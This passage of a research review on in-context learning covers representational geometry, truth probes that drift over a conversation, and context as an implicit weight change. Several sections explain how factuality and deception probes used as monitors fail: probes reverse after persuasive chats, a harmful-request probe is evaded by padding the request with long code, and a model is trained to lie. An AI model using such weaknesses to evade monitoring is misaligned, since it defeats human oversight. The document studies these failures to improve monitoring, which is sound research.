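|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Rises | Stays low | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Radius | Falls | Barely changes | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Dimension | Falls | Barely changes | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Rises sharply | Stays near zero | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Models learned labels along strong axes, and the two groups separated, but labels along weak axes were hard to learn and the groups hardly moved.

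These correlations don't show that separation causes accuracy. They pool different axes and different numbers of examples, both of which could affect the geometry and the answers independently. Causation could also run in reverse. If the model works out a sentence's likely label by some other route and that guess is present in the final layer, correct guesses will push the groups apart. Testing for a cause would require moving the groups and checking whether the answers change, which Xiong and colleagues did not do. The geometric changes that accompany learning from context also vary by task. Hosseini and colleagues found that paths through activation space straightened in some tasks but not in others.

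I would also be careful with the weakest axes for a more mundane reason.

The researchers computed each label from the sentence on its own, but in the prompt that sentence follows many others, which shift its vector. Along the 512th component, where the sentences differ very little, a small shift could move a sentence across the boundary. Some of the failure may therefore come from labels that no longer match the model's activations.

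### Why class averages fit the model's answers

To find out what kind of learning the answers resemble, Xiong and colleagues compared them with the predictions of six simple learners that worked from the same final-layer vectors. The prototype learner fitted best. It averages the vectors of all earlier examples with each label and gives a new sentence the label of the nearer average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_{c}\ \|z - m_c\|^2$$

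where $z$ is the new sentence's vector and $m_c$ is the average for label $c$. The other five learners included one that remembers every example separately and one that adjusts a linear boundary after each error by gradient descent, the method to which some theories liken in-context learning itself.

A transformer could plausibly compute something like these averages, because a head that spreads its attention over many examples with the same label outputs an average of their values. The good fit doesn't prove that the model does this. The final-layer vectors already reflect whatever the model has learned from the context, so the model may have done much of the classification before the prototype rule is applied.

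Some of the linear learners labelled the sentences more accurately than the model did, using the same vectors, so the activations contained information about the labels that the model did not use. A prototype learner leaves out such information because it uses only the centre of each group and does not account for which directions are noisy.

Suppose the sentence vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along a strong axis and 1 along a weak one, and the label depends on the weak axis. The true centres of the two groups are about 1.6 apart along the weak axis and the same along the strong one. But with 100 examples of each label, the measured averages will typically differ by about 1.4 along the strong axis by chance. When the learner compares a new sentence with these averages, this chance difference affects the result far more than the real one, because sentences vary ten times as much along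 the strong axis. The learner would be right only about 54 per cent of the time. A learner that can weight each direction separately could learn to ignore the strong axis and do much better.

If the label depends on the strong axis instead, the centres are about 16 apart and the prototype learner makes almost no mistakes. This kind of learner would therefore be enough to produce the gap between strong and weak axes. On this account, training sets the limit both by determining which directions vary most and by giving the model a way of learning that depends on those directions.

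### Separate groups with the wrong labels

A model can also separate the groups and still answer wrongly. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, gave base models sentences to classify as joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise. In one condition, they consistently swapped the category words in the examples, for instance labelling joyful sentences "Anger". Accuracy was low whether they scored the answers by the new labels or the original ones. Yet capacity at the last token was about as high as with the correct words, so the models had separated the groups but had not connected them to their new names.

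The choice of examples had a similar effect. With five correctly labelled examples, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which examples were used, while capacity in the final layer hardly changed. High capacity is therefore not enough for a correct answer. The closer match that Xiong and colleagues found may be partly due to their labels, since the digits 0 and 1 have little prior meaning for a context to override.

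### A subspace that persists across contexts

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and names the object. Llama-3.1 70B got 75 per cent right with one example and 88 per cent with 24.

From about the middle of the network onward, the researchers found a subspace, or set of directions, in which the arrangement of the concepts stayed much the same from layer to layer. The arrangement also became more similar across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew. To test whether the model uses this subspace, they corrupted the description in the question and restored only the part of the vector in that subspace. Around layer 42, this recovered 98 per cent of the lost log-probability of the correct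 answer. Restoring a random subspace with the same number of dimensions recovered much less.

They also took the difference between two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the subspace under another set, and added it there. This moved the model's preference towards the intended concept almost as much as when the difference came from the same set of examples, which is good evidence that the relations between concepts in the subspace affect the answer.

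The persistence that Xu and colleagues found is weaker evidence for a limit set by training. They began with the directions that account for 95 per cent of the variance, so their method favours strong directions, and they acknowledge that it can miss weaker ones that matter. Removing the subspace made the correct answer less likely but did not destroy performance, which suggests that other directions also carry useful information. None of their contexts called for rearranging the concepts, as a redefined week does. Their result is compatible with the limit that Xiong and colleagues describe, but doesn't test it.

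### One mistake that should change every answer

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used four made-up words, each with a correct response of "left" or "right". Occasionally, all four correct responses reversed without warning. After a reversal, a model that infers the hidden rule can correct all four responses after a single mistake, while a model that learns each word separately has to make a mistake on every word.

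Across eleven Llama and Qwen base models, only 16.2 per cent of sessions showed this kind of inference. In those sessions, the direction separating the vectors for the two rules was more consistent from word to word. A linear decoder trained to tell the rules apart on two of the words was right 85 per cent of the time on the other two, compared with 75 per cent in sessions without inference. The identity of the words could be decoded almost perfectly in both kinds of session.

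Information about the rule was often available even when the models failed to use it. In sessions without inference, a decoder could identify the current rule about 90 per cent of the time just before a new word appeared. The better linear learners similarly found unused information in the moral sentences.

Zeng and Wang then trained the models to make the directions between conditions more parallel, without training them to predict the task's text. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 43.2 per cent. Ordinary training on sequences from the task raised it to 76.1 per cent and also made the geometry more regular. The geometric training required information about each trial's rule, response and outcome, so some of its benefit may come from that information rather than the geometry.

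Both kinds of training changed the weights, so neither result shows what a context can do by itself. But the results support the broader claim that training limits what a model can learn from context, because the same task became easier after the weights changed. They don't show that the limit depends on the strength of an axis, because Zeng and Wang didn't compare rules along strong axes with rules along weak ones.

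## How a conversation changes what a model represents as true

A linear probe can often classify a statement as true or false from a model's activations. Researchers usually fit such probes to short, isolated statements, and some hope to use them as lie detectors for chat models. This works only if the concept direction for truth means the same thing late in a chat as in the statements used to fit the probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. After some conversations, the probe ranked false answers above true ones.

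### Fitting a probe to yes and no

The Google DeepMind researchers collected yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as if the model had already answered, and saved the residual-stream vector at the answer token. They fitted a probe, a logistic regression that predicts from this vector whether the answer is correct, and kept a tenth of the questions for testing. They balanced the question set so that the probe couldn't succeed by recognising "Yes" or "No".

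The fitted probe gives each question $q$ and answer $a$ a score

$$\phi(q,a) = w \cdot h(q,a) + b$$

where $h(q,a)$ is the vector at the answer token, and the fit determines the direction $w$ and the number $b$. A positive score classifies the answer as factual. Because the researchers supply the answer, they can score both the true and the false one in any context, whichever the model would have given itself.

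The margin adds up how far the probe places the true answer above the false one over a set of questions $Q$:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q \in Q} \big(\phi(q, a_{\text{true}}) - \phi(q, a_{\text{false}})\big)$$

One of the questions is "Do you experience qualia?", where qualia are subjective conscious experiences. Lampinen and colleagues count "No" as the correct answer. The margins below are for this question alone and use made-up scores.

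| | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| After the conversation | −3 | −1 | −2 |

After the conversation, both answers are on the non-factual side, but the false one now scores higher, so the margin is negative. A shift common to all answers can't have caused this change in their order along the direction, because lowering both scores by the same amount would have left the margin at 3.

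The researchers tracked the margin over a conversation by asking the same questions after each turn (a user's message and the model's reply). Later text can't change earlier vectors, so a falling margin shows that the model represents an answer differently when the question comes later.

### Why opposite day is in the training set

Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the probe to questions with no other text in the context. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user declares opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gives two false replies, one of them that the Earth is larger than the sun. The declaration alone greatly weakened the separation between true and false answers, and the two false replies reversed it. A similar probe for ethics also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly.

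This reversal suggests a problem with how the probe was fit. When the context contains only a question, the true answer is also the one a well-behaved model should give, so the training data can't distinguish the two. On opposite day they differ, and the probe seems to have followed the answer the model should give.

The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training set, labelled with the real answers. A direction that tracks the expected answer misclassifies these examples, so the new probe has to use a direction that works whether or not the user has asked for inverted answers. They used this stricter probe to follow the longer conversations.

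### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

One of the two main conversations is part of a published exchange about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, energy centres in some Indian religious traditions, and eventually calls itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues included this dramatic script because its questions have less ambiguous answers than those about consciousness.

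In both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic went from positive to negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The probe could read factuality reliably from about layers 24 to 26 onward, and the reversal appeared in most of the layers after that. In the consciousness conversation, all answers also shifted somewhat towards the non-factual side, as in the made-up example.

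The model's own answers changed as well. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The effect extends somewhat beyond the topic of the conversation. Accuracy fell by more than a quarter on questions such as "Are you a large language model?", which don't mention chakras, after a script in which the model claims to be a god.

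The stable margin for general facts is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose the layer to analyse partly by how well the probe classified general questions in these same conversations, which favours layers where the representation of general facts is stable. But the model's answers don't depend on the choice of layer, and 95 per cent of them were still correct.

The reversal also occurs without labelled training data. Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a direction that classifies answers to yes/no questions consistently, without using labels for which answers are true. In 70 of 100 runs, it found a direction that classified at least 90 per cent of the general questions correctly in a short prompt. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance, some even on the general questions.

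### Scripts, arguments and stories

Lampinen and colleagues inserted finished scripts of both conversations into Gemma's context as if they were its own chat history. They also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly, changing the user's messages only where its replies made this necessary, and the margin reversed in a similar way. This is expected, because a transformer has no separate record of whether it wrote a reply.

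In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing.

A single exchange at the end of a conversation can also undo much of the shift. The researchers added one to the chakras conversation, in which the user tells the model that it has been under evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its responses. The model then criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for general questions got worse, although the model still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

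Stories had much less effect. When the user asked for science fiction and the model wrote about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still far smaller than that of the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to the explicit fictional framing. The format may matter too, because a story is one long reply to one request, while in the conversations the model's replies repeatedly affirm a position. A multi-turn role-play that the user clearly labels as fiction would help separate these explanations.

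The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. There was little reliable change in the 4-billion-parameter version, which may make less use of its context. The researchers couldn't repeat the consciousness test on Qwen3 14B, because it answered only 52.2 per cent of those questions correctly even without a conversation.

### Steering that pushes the other way

The main probe reads the vector after the answer, so it can't show what led the model to that answer. For a steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes" when the context contained only a question.

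After the chakras conversation, the same vector made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely on the consciousness questions, even though their margin had reversed too. So we can't predict from a reversed margin whether steering will reverse. Checking a steering vector in one long conversation also isn't enough, since it may behave differently in another.

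The researchers say this experiment doesn't test whether the factuality direction at the answer token influences the model's behaviour. The two directions come from different positions and have different functions. The researchers also tested only a few conversations and concepts, and asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. Most importantly, they did not establish a mechanism for the shifts.

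### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play is the most natural interpretation. On this interpretation, the conversation sets up a character, and the vectors represent what that character would assert. The margin should then switch as soon as the character does, as it did in the argument between two models, and the effects should be weaker when the model narrates a story without claiming that it is true. The success of replayed scripts also fits, but it is weaker evidence because any account based on the text in the context would predict it.

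A later study suggests that a model can play a character without representing the character's beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical people and generic figures from past eras. A detailed system prompt, an instruction placed before the chat, made the model adopt the character's identity in every test. The researchers then used a truth probe on false claims the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. The model spoke in character, but the probe's scores changed little. They were slightly higher than the scores for comparable falsehoods the character would have rejected, and still far from those for true statements.

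The conflict more likely comes from the scripts than from which turn each study read. A system prompt describes a character, but in the chakras conversation the model has already made the disputed claims several times. If that difference explains the conflict, the role-play account is incomplete without a reason why repeating a claim in character has an effect that adopting the character doesn't. Sturgeon and colleagues read the vector at the end of a statement in the user's turn, while Lampinen and colleagues read an answer in the model's own turn. This probably doesn't explain the conflict, because moving the statements into the model's turn made little difference to the historical results.

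Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give other evidence in *The Assistant Axis* that conversations move a model towards or away from a role. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations over the response tokens. The difference between the default assistant's average and the average for the other roles is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Steering the models away from the assistant's end made them more likely to take on other identities, so the direction affects behaviour.

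Lu and colleagues then had three other models play the user in chats of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed in the assistant's usual range when the chat was about coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three tested models and with all three simulated users.

The text of the latest user message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10 per cent of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on the position of the previous reply. That would fit the rapid switching in the argument script.

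However, a message about grief differs from one about a software bug at every stage of a chat, so the prediction may work largely by recognising the type of conversation. This could hide a gradual build-up within each chat. The researchers also point out that the user's messages depend on what came before. Lu and colleagues did not measure factuality, and Lampinen and colleagues did not measure the Assistant Axis, so we don't know whether the margin reverses at the same time as a model leaves its usual role.

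### Updating a belief about the situation

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) treats context as evidence. It uses "belief" to mean the probability that a model in effect assigns to a hidden concept, such as the kind of person who is speaking. Each example in the context can raise or lower this probability, while a steering vector changes the probability the model starts from.

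They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, using up to 128 question-and-answer exchanges. Each question presented a statement and asked whether it was something the model would say. The answers in the context consistently matched a persona, for instance someone who believes that life has no meaning. After $N$ such examples and with steering strength $m$, their equation for the log-odds of another answer in character is

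$$L = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

Here $b$ is the model's initial inclination, $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, $\alpha$ makes each further example count for less, and $a$ converts steering strength into log-odds. The researchers fitted all four numbers to the model's behaviour.

Suppose $b = -4$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, so that the log-odds without steering are $L = -4 + 0.5\sqrt{N}$. The probability of an answer in character is about 2 per cent with no examples, 12 per cent after 16, 50 per cent after 64 and 88 per cent after 144. The log-odds grow slowly, but the probability rises steeply around the point where the log-odds cross zero. A steering vector that adds 1 to the log-odds moves that point from 64 examples to 36.

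The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average behaviour on held-out data. The equation describes the curves well, but the held-out data tested only new steering strengths on the same personas. An equation with four adjustable numbers could also fit many smooth curves of this shape, whether or not the model does anything like weighing evidence. Bigelow and colleagues note that they tested only concepts with two alternatives and one way of making steering vectors, and still need to test larger models.

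Under this account, each reply in which the model claims to be conscious adds evidence that it is the sort of speaker who makes such claims. The answers, and perhaps the margin, should change slowly at first and quickly around a crossover point. Claims that are initially less plausible to the model should take more turns to reach that point. This account is more specific than the role-play account but compatible with it, because the model's belief could be about which role the conversation calls for.

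The results from longer conversations also show where the equation needs more detail. In the argument script, a single running total of evidence can't explain why the margin switches with the speaker, so the model would have to keep a separate estimate for each side. The steering results are a bigger problem, because the effect of the steering vector reversed after the chakras conversation. In the equation, a steering vector adds the same amount $a\,m$ to the log-odds whatever the context contains, so its effect can shrink near 0 or 100 per cent but never reverse. Lampinen and colleagues used a vector for "Yes" rather than for a persona, so this doesn't refute the equation for the cases it was fitted to, but the equation can't yet describe steering in conversations generally.

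### Measuring something other than truth

The conversations may also have revealed that the probe never measured truth. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this can happen with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so if a probe is fitted only to those conversations, its training labels can't show which one the probe tracks.

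Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A probe fitted only to conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 in conversations with the rival. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.006 is an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained the true bit.

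The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have just read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model represents facts it has to infer, but it does show that a reversed probe is not enough to conclude that the model no longer represents what is true.

The first probe in the opposite-day experiment had this ambiguity, and adding opposite-day examples addressed it in the same way as fitting to both ally and rival. But those examples cover only one way that truth and the expected answer can differ. No training example came from a conversation in which the model's own earlier replies had led it to a false position. The stricter probe may therefore track something like "consistent with what this conversation treats as real". For the general questions used in training, that would usually match the truth, even on opposite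 day, when everyone understands that the answers are false.

Researchers could test this account by adding questions from several long, misleading conversations to the probe's training set, labeling them with the real answers, and trying the new probe on a different conversation. If the new probe classified true answers as factual, the activations would still contain the truth, and the old direction would have been a poor way to read it. If it failed despite a varied training set, that would be some evidence that the truth is no longer linearly readable at that position.

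Ordinary conversations can also reveal a mismatch between truth and what a probe measures. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, fitted a probe to the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to short factual questions, then left it unchanged while users asked again or suggested other answers. The probe's score rose when the model corrected a wrong answer, but it also rose when the model repeated one, on 79 of 80 such questions from TriviaQA. Tran concludes that the score goes with the answer the model keeps rather than with truth. The pattern held on new questions for this model, and Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran cleaned up its answers, but it did not hold for four other models. It may be specific to certain probes and models.

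A change in the direction that separates true from false could also weaken a probe. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the difference between a model's activations for true and false responses to the same statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the two differences were almost at right angles in early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, though never identical. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed.

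If the direction representing truth rotates by an angle $\theta$ and keeps its length, a probe fixed to the old direction measures only $\cos\theta$ of that length. A 60-degree rotation halves the probe's margin, and the margin becomes negative only when the rotation exceeds 90 degrees. So the partial rotation that Adarsh and colleagues found in the middle layers could make a probe less sensitive, but it would not explain the reversal in the chakras conversation. Their passages were also background documents, not earlier turns of a chat.

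### Probes and features late in a chat

Under all three readings, a conversation can make a factuality probe unreliable as a monitor. Suppose a company fits a probe to short questions and stops a chat whenever the probe scores one of the model's statements as false. After the chakras conversation, this monitor would tend to pass false claims about chakras and stop the chat over true ones. A check on general facts would not reveal the problem, because the probe still classifies those correctly.

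Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Researchers label an autoencoder's features by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature labelled from short texts could represent something else late in a conversation.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace part of this difficulty to the training objective of sparse autoencoders. This objective treats the activation at each token as an independent draw from one fixed distribution and assumes that about the same number of features is enough at every position. Neither assumption held in the two language models they measured. Activations varied in more dimensions later in a text, so they probably need more features there. The activations at the preceding 500 tokens could also account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one.

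Their proposed remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts:

$$x_t = x_t^{\text{predictable}} + x_t^{\text{novel}}$$

A learned attention step estimates the predictable part from the earlier activations. The novel part is the remainder, at right angles to the predictable part, and the method represents only the novel part with a few features. A topic or speaking style that lasts for many turns should appear mainly in the predictable part, while a new word or event appears in the novel part. In tests by Lubana and colleagues, the predictable part divided stories into events and followed smooth paths that distinguished the user's turns from the assistant's.

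This could help a monitor notice that a conversation has moved to unfamiliar material. But separating slow changes from fast ones doesn't guarantee that a direction in either part keeps its meaning, and Lubana and colleagues did not test whether their method prevents factuality from reversing. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead trains a sparse autoencoder on the average activation over a span such as a whole turn. Averaging removes much of the detail that varies from token to token and should leave broad properties such as topic or behaviour. Like the first method, it addresses the time scale of the features but not whether their meaning stays constant.

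Length alone can also make a probe fail. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed 13.69 per cent of these requests in short prompts. When the researchers surrounded the requests with very large amounts of code, it missed 99.13 per cent.

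The averaging explains this failure. If 100 tokens of a request score +5 and 99,900 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is −0.994, almost the same as for the code alone. A probe that uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3.03 per cent of such requests in long prompts and raised false alarms on 1.23 per cent of harmless prompts. Training a probe on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much.

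Kramár and colleagues therefore largely solved the problem of finding a short signal in a long text. Their solution assumes that the signal still has the right sign when the probe finds it, and that assumption fails in the chakras conversation. Tests for deception probes have also begun to include long exchanges. The test set in *Telling FIBS* (2026) has conversations of up to 190,011 tokens, including some in which a model answers a factual question, analyses a long passage and then has to say whether its first answer was a lie.

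## Context described as a temporary change of weights

The earlier sections treated the weights as fixed and followed the activations, but the same computation can also be described as a temporary change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer's output with a context equals its output without that context after a suitable change to the MLP weights. They call the change implicit because the model never makes it. Some newer systems do change their weights, or something close to weights, as they read.

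### A change to one matrix that imitates a context

Take one block of a transformer, made up of attention followed by an MLP, and leave out the residual connection for now. Let $a$ be the attention output at the last token when the model reads that token without the context. With the context, the output is $a + d$, so $d$ is the difference the context makes, for instance what "river" adds at "bank". The MLP begins by multiplying this vector by a matrix $W$. (Vectors are columns here, so the matrix comes first.)

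Dherin and colleagues change the matrix by

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

and apply the new matrix to $a$ alone. Since $a^\top a = \|a\|^2$, this gives

$$\begin{aligned}
(W + \Delta W)\,a &= Wa + \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top a}{\|a\|^2} \\
&= Wa + Wd \\
&= W(a + d)
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is what the model computes with the context, so the rest of the MLP receives the same input either way and produces the same output.

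Suppose $W$ doubles the first number of a vector and triples the second, and let $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$. Then $Wd = (0, 3)$ and

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the context, the unchanged matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(2, 3)$. Without it, the changed matrix gives the same result:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

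The change has rank one, meaning all its columns are multiples of a single vector, here $Wd$. Other changes also work. Multiplying by $(1, 0)$ picks out a matrix's first column, so the second column of $\Delta W$ could contain any numbers. Dherin and colleagues choose the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and prove that it is unique.

### A different change for every query

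Now keep the context and ask about something else, so that $a = (0, 1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has nothing in common with the first change. If we used the first change for this query, the result would be $(0, 3)$, the same as with no context.

Adding the two changes would give a matrix that works for both queries, but it may fail for a third. Suppose another query has $a = (1, 1)$ and the context makes no difference to it, so $d = (0, 0)$. The correct result is $(2, 3)$. Any matrix that turns both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ into $(2, 3)$ must turn their sum, $(1, 1)$, into $(4, 6)$, so no single matrix can replace this context.

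Dherin and colleagues likewise suggest that no fixed weight change can exactly represent a context in a transformer, but they found approximate ones. For a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, they calculated the exact change for each of up to 100 queries and fitted one matrix to all of them. As they included more queries, the model's output on new queries, using this matrix without the context, came close to its output with the context. Linear regression is a favourable case because one set of coefficients summarises the examples for every query, whereas a long conversation contains many details that matter for only a few questions.

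The derivation also uses no facts about attention or language. We can rewrite any change to a matrix's input as a change to the matrix. If we replaced "cat" with "dog" in a prompt, the same formula would give a matrix that turns the result for one word into the result for the other. Dherin and colleagues point out that their theorem holds for recurrent networks and even for a model before training. An untrained transformer learns nothing useful from its context, so the theorem alone can't explain why a trained one learns something useful. We still have to explain $d$, which describes how the context moves the activations.

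### What the residual connection adds

A real transformer adds the MLP's input to its output. In the first example, that input is $(1, 1)$ with the context and $(1, 0)$ without it. Changing $W$ corrects the MLP's output, but the sum is still short by $d = (0, 1)$.

Dherin and colleagues add the missing $d$ to the MLP's final bias, a stored vector that the MLP adds to its output. A context is therefore fully equivalent to a rank-one change to a matrix plus an added vector. They liken the added vector to steering vectors and function vectors, but unlike those vectors, $d$ changes with the query. For a model with many layers, they repeat the procedure block by block. Getting the first block's output right gives the second block the right input, and so on through the last block.

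Gemma and Llama models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, showed that other weights can be used instead. In Llama, a rank-one change to the MLP's last matrix is enough. In Gemma, they change the stored scale that multiplies each entry of the MLP's output. The change in scale is the missing amount divided by the entry. If the entry is 0.001 and the missing amount is 1, the scale has to change by 1,000, so small rounding errors can have large effects.

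### Checking the equivalence on real models

In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Goldwaser and colleagues tested Gemma 3 1B with a prompt asking for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They then replaced the prompt with a new set of weight changes for each token of the reply. With 32-bit numbers, the changed model chose the same tokens as the original. With less precise 16-bit numbers, it agreed on 87.5 per cent of tokens, and a more stable version of the formula raised this to 100 per cent. The method also worked on a Falcon model and on prompts with images.

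These checks confirm the algebra and show that rounding errors are manageable, but not that the model learns by changing weights. To calculate the changes, the researchers first had to run the model with the context and record its activations, so the changed weights reproduce a result the model had already computed. Goldwaser and colleagues also caution that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer runs such a learning algorithm.

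*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended an earlier version of the theorem from the last token of the first block to every position in every block. The earlier version had mishandled the residual connection by leaving the token's own vector out of the MLP's input, and the paper corrected this. Its formula closely matched the outputs of a five-layer transformer, again on linear regression.

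The generalisation makes it harder to think of the change as something the model has learned. Each position needs its own change to $W$, so a block processing the 51-token sequences used by Innocenti and Achour needs 51 changes at once. They also calculate every change from the vector of the last token, so the change for an earlier position has to make up for the difference between its token and the last one, as well as for the effect of the context.

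### Whether in-context learning is gradient descent

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If a context acts like a change of weights, the change might be the one gradient descent would make if it trained on the examples in the prompt.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a case in which this is exactly true. The prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ related by an unknown linear rule, and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. A small regression model would do this with a matrix of coefficients $B$. If $B$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on the squared error over $N$ examples, with step size $\eta$, gives

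$$B = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad Bx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

An attention head computes the second expression if it skips the softmax and uses $x_i$ as keys, $y_i$ as values and $x$ as the query. Researchers call this linear attention.

Suppose the examples are $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, the new input is 3 and $\eta/N = 0.1$. Gradient descent moves the coefficient from 0 to $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 1$, so the prediction is 3. Attention gives the two examples attention weights of $1 \times 3 = 3$ and $2 \times 3 = 6$, and its output is $0.1 \times (3 \times 2 + 6 \times 4) = 3$. Both results are half the correct answer of 6, because a single step moves the coefficient only halfway to 2. The coefficient belongs to an imaginary regression model whose prediction the attention layer reproduces, and the transformer's own weights haven't changed.

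Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on random regression problems. The layer reached the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions. Trained models with more layers matched several steps and improved on plain gradient descent. The researchers expected these findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

Dherin and colleagues give a version for any transformer. They add the context one token at a time and calculate the equivalent weights after each token, which produces a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$ They then write each change in the weights as a step of gradient descent on some loss, the quantity that training reduces.

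This is mostly a restatement, because we can always choose a loss that fits the step. If a number $w$ goes from 5 to 7 and then to 4, we can call the first move a gradient step on the loss $-2w$ and the second a step on $3w$. Even a random walk can be described as gradient descent in this way. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the form is "an algebraic consequence of the additive structure of the weight updates". The informative part, in their view, is the content of each step, which measures how much one more token changes the attention output. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, their formula reduces to the exact result that von Oswald and colleagues found.

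They also tested this experimentally by training a small transformer's MLP weights on the same regression examples that they gave it as context. The error fell in much the same way in both cases, and the real and implicit weight changes pointed in similar directions. But both procedures were estimating the same linear rule, so some agreement is expected.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that such results are weak evidence about ordinary language models. The regression models learned from the same kind of task used to test them, while a language model learns from general text. The construction also requires the number of examples, $N$, to be known in advance, because $N$ is part of a fixed matrix.

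Shen and colleagues' best argument is that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, while a gradient step on the average error over all examples does not. They confirmed this difference in LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight examples. In-context learning therefore can't simply be this form of gradient descent, though a procedure that handled examples one at a time could also depend on order.

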